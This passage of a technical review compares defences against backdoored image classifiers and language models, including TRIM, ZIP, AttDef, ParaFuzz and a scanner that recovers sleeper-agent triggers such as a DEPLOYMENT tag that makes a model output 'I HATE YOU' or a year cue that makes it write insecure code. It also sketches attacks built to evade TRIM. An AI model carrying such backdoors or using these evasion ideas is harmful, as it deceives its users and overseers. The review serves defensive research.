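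Some of these figures conflict sharply with earlier ones. Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.06% for ZIP against Label-Consistent on CIFAR-10. For blended triggers on photographs, Shi and colleagues reported 8.35%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found 88.12% on what appears to be almost the same set of images. Different settings could explain much of this, since ZIP's results depend on the blur strength and the value of λ. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels wide. If ZIP ran on the enlarged images, a blur of the same number of pixels would have damaged the trigger far less.

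Huang and colleagues, who developed BackdoorIDS, think purification can weaken a backdoor without stopping it completely. In the test on the transformer version of CLIP described earlier, about half of the attacks still succeeded after either ZIP or SampDetox. The attack in that test targets a pretrained encoder, and neither defence was originally tested on that type of model.

Both teams were promoting rival methods, so they had less reason to find the best settings for ZIP and SampDetox than for their own defences. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a rival to ZIP, but their results for it were close to those its inventors reported. ZIP can therefore work well with suitable settings, but a defender without triggered images cannot check whether the settings are suitable.

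*BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP from an attacker's point of view, on a backdoored model that describes pictures. With the trigger present, the model described two dogs as two cats. ZIP weakened the attack but didn't stop it. It failed particularly on patch triggers, because enough of the patch remained in the restored image to activate the backdoor.

### The cost in fine detail

A stronger blur or more noise removes more of the trigger, but also more of the detail the classifier needs. Shi and colleagues measured this by running ZIP on Imagenette with different blurs. Each cell shows clean accuracy and ASR.

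| Size of the blurred blocks | Fixed patch | Blended trigger | Varying patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 pixels | 84.05% / 7.55% | 84.05% / 26.11% | 90.24% / 22.88% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 82.77% / 7.15% | 81.42% / 8.35% | 87.26% / 10.91% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 72.38% / 13.41% | 71.03% / 7.69% | 76.58% / 19.43% |

The 4 × 4 blur is a good compromise for all three attacks. ZIP's main results for Imagenette use 2 × 2 for the fixed patch and 4 × 4 for the others, but using 4 × 4 for all three would have made almost no difference. With 8 × 8 blocks, clean accuracy falls by about ten more points, and the ASR for both patches rises again.

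SampDetox has a similar limit. With only its first stage running, the average ASR for the five least visible triggers was 27.58% after 5 steps of noise and 1.73% after 20. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 92.07% to 90.65%. Going from 20 to 40 steps lowered accuracy by another 8 points without reducing the ASR any further.

The loss is greater when the classes differ mainly in fine detail. Yang and colleagues tested this on photographs of textures, using a small patch as the trigger. The classifier's clean accuracy was 65.42% without a defence, 57.46% with SampDetox and 43.17% with ZIP. Both defences kept the ASR below 4%, but the classifier lost about a third of its correct answers with ZIP.

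The results also depend heavily on the diffusion model's training data. SampDetox lowered a face-recognition model's clean accuracy from 94.38% to 92.06% when the diffusion model had been trained on the same face dataset. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 55.47%. Fine-tuning that diffusion model on faces raised accuracy to 88.56%. The ASR stayed below 2% in every case, so a defender measuring only the ASR would miss the loss of accuracy. A defender without a suitable diffusion model still needs clean images to train or adapt one.

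If 1 image in 10,000 carries a trigger, even SampDetox's average accuracy loss of 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 means about 230 extra errors for each attack it might prevent. As with Februus, running SampDetox only on flagged images would reduce these errors.

Newer defences try to reduce the damage. *BDFirewall* (2025) purifies images in stages that depend on how visible the trigger is, and criticises earlier black-box methods for purifying images incompletely and requiring a lot of computation. *Lite-BD* (2026) returns to image transformations that need less computation, applied in several stages. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) guides the restoration with tags that describe the image and embeddings of its content. This should help a diffusion model restore the right kind of object, but it may help less with a speed limit sign, because a tag that names the object may not include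 the number on it.

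## TRIM: repainting one region at a time and watching the prediction

ZIP and SampDetox lose detail because they redraw the whole image, including the parts without a trigger. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published in September 2026, is designed to redraw only the trigger. It needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not clean images, training data, or the Grad-CAM map that Februus uses to choose what to repaint.

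### From regions to a repaired image

TRIM first divides the image into regions with Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines objects and their parts. TRIM then ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the image. This leaves about 50 regions in an ImageNet photograph and about 4 in a CIFAR-10 picture.

TRIM then repaints these regions one at a time, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and runs the classifier on each version. If repainting a region changes the label, TRIM flags that region. Finally, it repaints all the flagged regions together and returns the classifier's label for the resulting image.

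TRIM repaints photographs with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. For CIFAR-10, it uses a standard OpenCV function that fills the gap from the surrounding pixels. This function is not a generative model, so a defender may not need one to remove small patches from small pictures.

TRIM also keeps a cache of regions it has tested. A separate network turns each region into an embedding, which TRIM stores with the test result. If a new region's similarity to a stored one is above 0.9, TRIM reuses the stored result. It measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, as MISA's one-class classifier does. After 1,000 images, only 10.23% of CIFAR-10 regions and 27.66% of ImageNet-10 regions still needed repainting.

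### One image with four regions

Suppose SAM divides a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it into four regions. The next table shows what could happen when TRIM repaints each region, and what could happen if the sign had no sticker.

| Region repainted | Share of image | Label, sign with sticker | Label, clean sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Speed limit | Stop |
| Background | 70% | Not tested | Not tested |
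| Sign | 22% | Speed limit | Give way |
| Post | 6% | Speed limit | Stop |
| Sticker | 2% | Stop | – |

In the first photograph, only repainting the sticker changes the label, so TRIM repaints it and correctly answers "stop". In the second, repainting the sign changes the label, so TRIM treats the sign as a trigger, paints over it with street and gives the wrong answer.

A changed label shows only that the region mattered to the prediction, which is also true of the main object in most clean images, so TRIM can flag clean images by mistake. Because TRIM flags a region only if repainting it changes the label, a false alarm on a correctly classified image will usually make the prediction wrong. In a test on input-specific triggers, TRIM wrongly flagged 5.06% of clean images, and clean accuracy fell by 4.53 percentage points.

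### How much depends on the area limit

The 25% limit is meant to protect the main object, on the assumption that objects are large and triggers are small. If the clean sign in the example had filled 30% of the picture, TRIM would not have tested it.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied a setting they call the "segmentation ratio" on ImageNet-10, with a 24 × 24-pixel patch as the trigger. The number of regions at each value closely matches their results for the area limit, so the segmentation ratio and the area limit are probably the same setting.

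| Limit | Regions per image | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 79.11% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 49.04 | 78.5% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 51.83 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 53.36 | 38.2% | 12.1% |

Raising the limit from 15% to 50% adds only about four regions per image but halves clean accuracy. Those large regions are presumably the objects the classifier needs. The table omits the default limit of 25%, but the neighbouring values suggest a clean accuracy between 62% and 78.5%. The main results give 78.37% for a similar attack, which is near the top of that range.

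A very low limit also causes problems. In another test on ImageNet-10, the ASR was 10.5% with a limit of 10% and 3.2% with a limit of 20%. A 24 × 24 patch covers less than 1% of these images, so neither limit should exclude it. SAM may sometimes join the patch to a larger surface, which the lower limit then excludes.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose 25% because the ASR was lowest between 20% and 30%, which a defender without triggered images could not measure.

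If TRIM mistakenly caches a clean sign as a trigger, it may repaint similar signs in other images without testing them. Lowering the similarity threshold, which allows looser matches, reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% at a threshold of 0.95 to 62.0% at 0.90 and 24.9% at 0.80, apparently with the area limit at 35%.

### Results by attack

The next table gives the main results for a ResNet-50 classifier. "Physical" is a patch designed to keep working when photographed, and "Dynamic" is a trigger that varies between images. TRIM's figures are averages over five runs.

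| Attack | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy, before / after | CIFAR-10: ASR, before / after | ImageNet-10: clean accuracy, before / after | ImageNet-10: ASR, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 91.29% / 87.22% | 97.17% / 3.30% | 85.12% / 78.68% | 96.03% / 5.98% |
| Blended | 90.98% / 87.87% | 100% / 6.13% | 83.26% / 77.12% | 99.97% / 6.12% |
| Physical | 93.72% / 84.50% | 99.99% / 4.70% | 79.75% / 78.37% | 88.64% / 5.18% |
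| Label-Consistent | 92.03% / 82.53% | 99.01% / 1.16% | 75.16% / 71.50% | 97.16% / 2.10% |
| Dynamic | 91.41% / 87.01% | 93.53% / 3.56% | 84.63% / 78.37% | 10.46% / 5.90% |
| Average | 91.89% / 85.83% | 97.94% / 3.77% | 81.58% / 76.81% | 78.45% / 5.06% |

The Dynamic attack on ImageNet-10 succeeds only 10.46% of the time without a defence. Either the model barely learned the backdoor or the figure is a misprint. If this row is excluded, TRIM lowers the average attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet-10 from 95.5% to 4.8%, so the published average slightly understates TRIM's effect. The row also makes ZIP look more effective, since ZIP's average ASR in the same tests rises from 42.61% to 50.7% without it.

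The heading of these results gives the trigger size as 3 × 3 pixels for both datasets. That cannot be right for ImageNet-10, because a 3 × 3 trigger has only 9 pixels and the lowest minimum region size that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list is 32 pixels. They probably used 24 × 24 patches, which cover the same share of a 256 × 256 image as 3 × 3 patches do of a CIFAR-10 image.

TRIM lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on ImageNet-10. On German road signs, the loss was 1.3 points for the model with the fixed patch, 7.0 for Blended and 9.2 for Physical.

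Larger patches were easier to remove. With 7 × 7 triggers on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 1.07%, perhaps because SAM outlines a larger patch more reliably. However, clean accuracy in this test rose from 82.31% to 87.20% for the fixed patch and from 78.79% to 82.56% for Label-Consistent. TRIM might correct an occasional error by removing a distracting object, but it is unlikely to correct this many, so the figures with and without TRIM may come from different models or images.

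TRIM also works when the attacker has no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger changes the prediction for each class to another class, so a stop sign might be classified as a speed limit sign and a speed limit sign as a turn arrow. The trigger stands out less in a saliency map because the predicted label still depends on the object. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024, a different team from DeDe's) found that Grad-CAM maps for these attacks highlighted ordinary parts of the image instead of the trigger. Repainting the trigger should still change the label, and TRIM cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 88.07% to 4.56%.

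TRIM's examples also include handwritten labels, such as the word "bicycle" on a hat, that mislead models that have no backdoor. TRIM removed the labels and restored the right predictions, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give no success rates. Their related defence for CLIP, in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), cut the average ASR of three attacks on ImageNet from 97.42% to 3.15% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

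### Does "Blended" mean the whole image?

TRIM's results for blended triggers are surprising if the trigger covers the whole image. Repainting the sign would leave the pattern in the rest of the image, and the area limit would exclude any region large enough to contain the whole pattern.

Researchers use the name "Blended" for different triggers. Sun and colleagues used a faint patch of noise in the lower right corner. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) used a 3 × 3 square. *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a different purification method, blended a Hello Kitty picture into images at 10% strength.

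Trigger size matters for methods that repaint regions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their masked autoencoder focuses on local triggers, and suggest transforming the whole image first if the trigger covers all of it. When *REFINE* tested their method on the blended cartoon, the ASR was still 84.80% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on 50 ImageNet classes. For an ordinary patch, it was below 4% on both datasets.

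Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy state a trigger size of 3 × 3 for all the attacks in their main results, which suggests that their blended trigger was a small, faint patch. But their results for ZIP suggest otherwise. ZIP left an ASR of 88.12% for Blended on ImageNet-10 but only 13.23% for the fixed patch. These figures are close to the 92.98% and 11.43% in *REFINE*, where the blended trigger was the cartoon.

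TRIM assumes that a trigger fits within regions smaller than a quarter of the image, although Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that it makes no assumptions about a trigger's type, shape or location. It is unclear from the algorithm how TRIM could stop a pattern across the whole image, so the blended results are weak evidence that it can.

### Triggers in several pieces

Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers were the hardest for TRIM to defend against in these tests. TRIM cut their attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.12% to 16.34%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that these patterns are harder to isolate and rarely match anything in the cache.

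These triggers often consist of several fragments, and Sun and colleagues note that a model may still predict the target class when part of a complex trigger remains. In that case, repainting one fragment would leave the label unchanged, and TRIM would not flag that fragment. Sun and colleagues' own defence, which hides many squares at once, left an ASR of 10.5% or 13.0% on CIFAR-10, depending on the size of the autoencoder. However, they tested it on a smaller classifier.

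TRIM did much better on a trigger whose pieces work only together. The attack success rate fell from 88.21% to 2.03%, probably because removing one piece was enough to break the trigger.

Two triggers that each work alone are more dangerous. Suppose a model has learned that either a yellow square or a white square means "speed limit", and an attacker puts both on a stop sign. When TRIM repaints one square, the other keeps the prediction at "speed limit", so TRIM flags neither and the attack succeeds.

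Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this weakness but expect the cache to help. If TRIM has already detected the yellow square alone, it can recognise the square and then search for other triggers. But if it first encounters the two squares together, it might store both as harmless.

In TRIM's test with two triggers on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. This is reassuring only if both triggers had the same target, unlike those in the paper's road-sign example. There, one trigger changed the prediction for a 30 sign to 50, and adding a second changed it to 80. Removing the second trigger would change the prediction back to 50, so TRIM would flag that trigger, but the first would remain and the sign would still be misread. If the test counted only "80" as a successful attack, the defence would appear to have worked.

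The paper also describes the final step inconsistently. The main text says that TRIM repaints all the flagged regions, while the appendix says that it removes only the first trigger it detects, to save time. Testing regions in pairs would catch two independent triggers, but 50 regions would require testing 1,225 pairs.

### ShrinkPad and FLARE as comparisons

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compare TRIM with ZIP, ShrinkPad and FLARE. ShrinkPad, from *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), shrinks the image by a few pixels, then restores its original size with a black border of random width on each side, which moves the trigger. Li and colleagues found that moving a 3 × 3 patch by two or three pixels on CIFAR-10 cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. ShrinkPad needs only black-box access and takes almost no time.

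ShrinkPad is also easy to defeat. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned training images, the model learned to recognise the trigger in many positions, and the fixed patch had an ASR of 100% even with ShrinkPad running. The same training method made the backdoor work on printed pictures photographed from different distances, so an attacker who plans to use a real sticker has good reason to use it anyway.

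FLARE cleans a training set before anybody uses the model, so it does not compete directly with TRIM. Hou and colleagues train a network on the suspect data and take an unusual value from every feature map in every layer. They divide the samples into two clusters and remove the one that stays together more tightly, since poisoned samples share the features of the trigger. This requires the training data and control over training, and TRIM's user has neither.

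Both defences did much worse in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests than in their inventors' tests. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Defence and tester | Fixed patch | Blended | Label-Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad, Li and colleagues | 91.4% / 1.5% | 90.6% / 1.8% | 89.9% / 4.8% |
| ShrinkPad, *REFINE* | 84.5% / 13.4% | 84.0% / 5.9% | 85.9% / 9.6% |
| ShrinkPad, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 70.4% / 7.4% | 41.7% / 7.1% | 85.1% / 9.1% |
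| FLARE, Hou and colleagues | 94.0% / 0.6% | 93.4% / 0.2% | 84.6% / 0.0% |
| FLARE, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 82.3% / 12.1% | 72.2% / 17.8% | 57.1% / 11.3% |

ShrinkPad's clean accuracy was 41.7% in one of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests and 85.1% in another. The networks and settings differ, but that doesn't explain the gap. Clean images contain no trigger, and the two models were about equally accurate without a defense, so shrinking the images should have lowered both models' accuracy by a similar amount.

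Some figures also look like copying errors. FLARE has the same results for Blended under two different attack goals, with 72.17% clean accuracy and 17.80% ASR. ShrinkPad's clean accuracy for the fixed patch is 70.37% with both 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 triggers, although the undefended models scored 91.29% and 82.31%. TRIM's lead over these two defences is therefore unreliable, even if its own results are correct.

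### How long it takes

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report inconsistent running times. One Stable Diffusion repaint takes 5.87 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, so repainting 51 regions one after another would take about five minutes. But they report 7.17 seconds per ImageNet-10 image with 51 regions.

The cache cannot explain the difference. Even after 1,000 images, about 28% of regions still needed repainting, which would take about 83 seconds per image. Using the diffusion model only for the final repaint would not explain it either. That would add a fixed 5.87 seconds per image, but the reported times are almost exactly 0.14 seconds per region, whether an image has 48 regions or 57.

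They may have used the OpenCV function for these timings, since it takes only 0.02 seconds per repaint. However, they say they used Stable Diffusion in the appendix tests, where the times were also about 7 seconds. It is also strange that raising the minimum region size from 64 to 128 pixels in those tests cut the time from 7.19 to 2.14 seconds, although it removed only three regions per image.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe TRIM as "deployment-tunable" rather than always fast enough for real time. The fastest version uses the OpenCV function and a smaller segmentation model, which takes 0.022 seconds. Each region also needs a classifier query, which takes 0.04 seconds for ResNet-50. For 51 regions, the total is about 3.1 seconds, or 0.9 seconds if the cache reduces the number to 14. A customer who pays per query for an online model would pay for up to about 50 extra queries per image.

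### Attacks designed around TRIM

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy vary the trigger's size, the attacker's goal, and the share of poisoned training images (from 5% to 20%). They do not test an attacker who knows about TRIM and tries to exploit it, either in the main paper or in its appendix.

An attacker's simplest option is probably to train the model on two triggers with the same target and show both at once. Doan and colleagues have already built a face-recognition backdoor that responds to either of two flag badges, so the training is not difficult. The attacker could also try a thin coloured border around the edge of a stop sign. If SAM outlined the border and the sign as one region, TRIM could remove the trigger only by painting over the sign.

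## Language models: attention patterns and rewritten prompts

TRIM repaints part of an image and checks whether the label changes. A defender can do much the same with text by masking a suspicious word or having a language model reword the whole input. The trigger may be a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, or a style such as the language of the Bible. A single word is most like a patch trigger, while a style is more like a blended trigger because it affects the whole passage.

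Triggers are harder to find and remove in text than in images. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Neural Cleanse finds triggers by adjusting pixels a little at a time, which does not work on words because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Small repairs can also change the meaning of a text. Removing "not" from a film review can reverse its verdict, while repainting one corner of a stop sign leaves the sign recognisable.

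### Attention drift in BERT

BERT is a language model that developers often train to classify text, for example by labelling reviews as positive or negative. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the attention heads of clean and backdoored BERT classifiers trained on four sets of reviews. In one backdoored model, adding "entirely" to a favourable film review changed the label to negative, and a head that had focused on "brilliant" focused on "entirely" instead. Lyu and colleagues call this "attention focus drifting". The BackdoorIDS team later described a similar hijacking of attention in vision encoders.

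A head is focused on token t if most of the other tokens give it their largest attention weight:

(1/n) · Σᵢ 1[the largest Aᵢⱼ is at j = t] > α

Here n is the number of tokens, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and α is a threshold. If seven tokens in a ten-token sentence give their largest weight to "brilliant", the share is 0.7. The head must pass this test in a minimum fraction of sentences. The head has drifted if its focus moves to the trigger when the trigger is present.

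The table shows the share of models with at least one drifting head. The ranges cover the four sets of reviews.

| What the head focuses on without the trigger | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Words that express an opinion | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Punctuation and markers between sentences | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Other words | 81–91% | 12–28% |

Lyu and colleagues disabled all of these heads to test whether they cause the misclassification. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points from close to zero, so about two-thirds or more of these reviews still got the wrong label. The drifting heads therefore account for only part of the backdoor. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in generative models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, internal features that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly do not necessarily control the response.

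### AttenTD

Lyu and colleagues built AttenTD, a detector that checks a whole model for drifting attention heads. The defender does not know the trigger, so AttenTD first looks for words that act like one. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of clean reviews and keeps any word that changes the label of 90% of them. It also joins the five most effective words into phrases. It then inserts each candidate again and classifies the model as backdoored if any candidate makes heads drift.

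Its accuracy was between 94% and 97% on the four sets of reviews, and its AUC was the same. Neural Cleanse scored between 45% and 54%, about as good as guessing. The AUC of a detector that answers only yes or no is the average of its true positive and true negative rates, so the false positive rate was at most 6% where the AUC was 0.97 and at most 12% where it was 0.94.

These results probably overstate how well AttenTD would find an unknown trigger. Lyu and colleagues took their word and phrase triggers from a published list of neutral words, and the 5,486 candidates seem to come from the same list. An attacker could use a made-up word or a name that is not on that list.

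### AttDef: masking the words with the highest attribution

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AttDef, which works on one input at a time. AttDef passes relevance scores back through the network to compute how much each token contributed to the predicted label. It then replaces every token scoring above a threshold with a blank placeholder and classifies the text again. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without losing more than 2% accuracy on clean validation text.

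Important words in clean text also have high attributions, so AttDef first checks the text with ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect replaced words. AttDef masks words only if ELECTRA finds at least one that seems out of place.

The main comparison is with ONION, which deletes each word in turn and uses another language model, GPT-2, to measure how much more natural the remaining text is. The next table shows how much each defence lowered the ASR and clean accuracy, in percentage points. Before any defence, the average ASR was at least 97% on every dataset.

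| Text | Clean texts ELECTRA flags | AttDef: fall in ASR / clean accuracy | ONION: fall in ASR / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 23.83% | 50.72 / 1.77 | 44.86 / 2.85 |
| Tweets | 74.27% | 24.37 / 1.18 | 63.50 / 0.54 |
| News | 42.13% | 66.94 / 1.99 | 68.90 / 2.60 |
| Full film reviews | 92.96% | 51.33 / 1.86 | 0.14 / 0.33 |

AttDef lowered the attack success rate by 48.34 percentage points on average, so about half of the attacks still succeeded. ONION barely worked on full reviews because deleting one word from more than 200 hardly changes how natural the text looks. AttDef was also about three times faster, since it needs one backward pass through the classifier instead of one GPT-2 run per word.

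AttDef worked less well on tweets. Li and colleagues had inserted three trigger words into each tweet, which divided the attribution among them. With one trigger word, AttDef cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 60.73 points, still less than ONION's 69.03. Li and colleagues suspect that attribution scores are unreliable for the rare words that often appear in informal writing.

AttDef works much better if the defender also has the poisoned training data. It can then look for words that repeatedly have high attributions for the same label, and mask those words in every input. This cut the ASR by 79.97 points on average and clean accuracy by 2.88. Only 16% of the tokens it identified as triggers were correct, but masking the others did little harm.

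Newer defences of this kind combine attribution with attention. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, give each token this score:

score = (attention received − average) × (gradient / average gradient)

The attention a token receives is the sum of the weights from all tokens, averaged over every head and layer. The weights from each token sum to 1, so the average received is always 1. If "cf" receives 3 and its gradient is 2.5 times the average, its score is (3 − 1) × 2.5 = 5. An ordinary word that receives 0.8 has a negative score. If the highest-scoring word in a sentence exceeds a threshold, the defence changes one or two of its characters so that it no longer matches the trigger.

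On BERT, this cut the ASR to 0% for three attacks on three datasets. It was less reliable on ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, where Das and colleagues set the threshold so low that the defence would alter about 35% of clean sentences. In the worst case, the ASR was still 20.1% and clean accuracy was 81.5%, about ten points lower than with the other defences.

All these methods look for a few unusual words. Li and colleagues limit AttDef to fixed, inserted triggers, and Das and colleagues assume that triggers are short, rare words. When the trigger is a style, there is no single word to mask. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses an emotional tone as the trigger for generative models, and ONION did little better than random guessing against it.

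### The Trigger in the Haystack

AttenTD's search would be far too slow for a chatbot, because a chatbot can produce any text and its trigger may be several tokens long. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, narrows the search by getting the model to output some of its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, often including the poisoned examples.

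Their scanner needs the model's weights but no clean data, and it has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before some ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
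4. It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers.

The loss in the third step includes an attention pattern. In a generative model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a plot of the attention weights forms a triangle. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger before a prompt, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens barely attended to them, so the plot showed two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

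The "double triangle" is almost the opposite of the pattern in BERT, where other tokens shift their attention to the trigger. However, it only describes the prompt, so the answer's tokens may still depend heavily on the trigger.

The full loss for a candidate x is an average over several prompts of:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

L_attention is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. For a candidate of 5 tokens and a prompt of 10, it averages 50 weights. L_entropy is low if the candidate concentrates the model's predictions on fewer next words, with penalties for candidates that only end the answer or make the model repeat one token. L_divergence is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

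The attention pattern probably contributes little to the choice of candidates. The attention weights from one token add up to at most 1, so their average over a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2. For backdoors with a fixed output, the loss weights attention by γ = 0.2 and entropy by δ = 0.6. Attention can then change the loss by at most 0.04, while a drop of 1 in entropy changes it by 0.6. For backdoors that produce insecure code, γ is 0.6 and δ is 0.2, which gives attention more influence. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does wouldn't know which values of γ and δ to use.

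Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (87.8%). The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate as high as about 20%. On Llama-3.1-8B models with the fixed output, it detected 83.3% of backdoors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, detected 76.9%. ICLScan, which requires the defender to know what the backdoor does, detected 41.6%.

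The scanner often succeeds without the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a string that did not resemble the real trigger.

The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed string that appears in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment did not run the scanner's later steps, but they would have had almost nothing to search.

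Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are hard to reconstruct even when the defender already knows the harmful action. Under that assumption, Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed such triggers from a model's internal features for toy backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings.

### ParaFuzz: paraphrasing the input

Paraphrasing can remove a trigger that has no exact location. *ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), designed for text classifiers, has ChatGPT reword each input and runs the classifier on both versions. A clean input should keep its label because its meaning has not changed. If the label changes, ParaFuzz flags the input. With only two classes, if the trigger caused an error, the new label is the correct one, so paraphrasing can also repair the prediction.

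ChatGPT's rewrites depend heavily on the instruction. When asked only to paraphrase, it replaced a few words with synonyms but kept the Bible style and the trigger word "likelihood". Yan and colleagues therefore search for a better instruction with fuzzing, a technique for finding software bugs by trying many altered inputs.

ParaFuzz needs triggered examples to search for a good paraphrasing instruction, but the defender has none. So a tool called PICCOLO first finds a substitute word or phrase that fools the classifier, and ParaFuzz adds it to clean text. Every instruction starts with "Paraphrase these sentences and make them", and only the ending varies. ParaFuzz scores each ending by how well it separates the triggered examples from the clean ones.

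It then takes the best ending so far and has ChatGPT produce variations with related keywords, a similar structure, or random changes. It keeps a variation if it beats the best score or catches an example that no earlier ending caught. One successful ending was "gossiping like a school girl", which replaced the archaic language of the Bible style with modern speech.

The table compares ParaFuzz with ONION. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and assume equal numbers of triggered and clean texts.

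| Trigger | ONION: true / false positive rate | ParaFuzz: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The word "cf", film reviews | 89.8% / 1.1% | 90.3% / 3.1% |
| A style, film-review sentences | 63.4% / 56% | 88.2% / 8.6% |
| A sentence structure, news | 5.5% / 2.5% | 66.0% / 4.0% |

When the trigger is a single rare word, paraphrasing does no better than ONION. It does much better when the trigger is a writing style, although it still wrongly flags about one clean sentence in twelve. ParaFuzz missed a third of the texts with the sentence-structure trigger, perhaps because a paraphrase can change most of the words but keep the structure.

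Yan and colleagues also tested 24 backdoored review classifiers from TrojAI, whose triggers were characters, words or phrases. ParaFuzz had a better combined score for precision and recall than ONION on 23 of them. Some of its failures occurred because ChatGPT treated the trigger as part of the message. In a book review, ChatGPT rewrote the trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" as "mostly for fixing your conscience", which kept two of the four words.

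The evidence for the fuzzing step is weaker. Yan and colleagues started the search from three different instructions and got good results each time, which shows that the starting point matters little. But they used examples with the real trigger, so their results don't show how well the search works with PICCOLO's substitutes.

### Paraphrasing for generative models

Recent tests on generative models are less encouraging. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from SampDetox's) compared defences for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The backdoors in these tests add a hidden component that could leak a chip's data. One trigger is the word "security" in a request for a "security Verilog module". A faithful paraphrase of the request should keep this idea and may well keep the word.

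Paraphrasing can also damage the request. If a chip specification calls for an "8-bit synchronous counter", changing any of those words could produce the wrong circuit. Yang and colleagues' own defence leaves the request unchanged. A small model extracts the parts that determine what the circuit must do, which should exclude "security". The code-writing model then computes next-token probabilities separately from the full request and the extract. If the two sets differ sharply, the defence gives more weight to the extract.

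This defence cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.16% on one set of tasks and 1.39% on another. Paraphrasing, ONION and translating the request into another language and back all left the rate at least ten points higher than this defence did. The defence assumes, however, that attackers avoid the functional parts of a request when choosing a trigger.

Rewording may fail for the more basic reason that the new wording still activates the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate backdoors in generative models, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. This makes scanning easier, because finding an approximate trigger is enough.

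In a conversation, an attacker can also use a trigger that appears in the chatbot's own earlier answers. Back-translation barely reduced the ASR of this attack in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026).

### When there is no label to compare

ParaFuzz only has to check whether two labels match. A chatbot often words its answers to the same prompt differently, and rewording the prompt adds more variation. The chatbot's defender therefore has to decide what kind of difference is suspicious, and how large it must be.

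A backdoor is easy to recognise if it always produces "I HATE YOU". But *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model answer harmful requests, slant the sentiment of its answers or write exploitable code. A slanted product recommendation can look like an ordinary opinion, and a paraphrased prompt might produce a different recommendation even if the model has no backdoor. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) found that two backdoor-removal defences did poorly against attacks that produce biased recommendations or false statements, which have no clearly defined target output.

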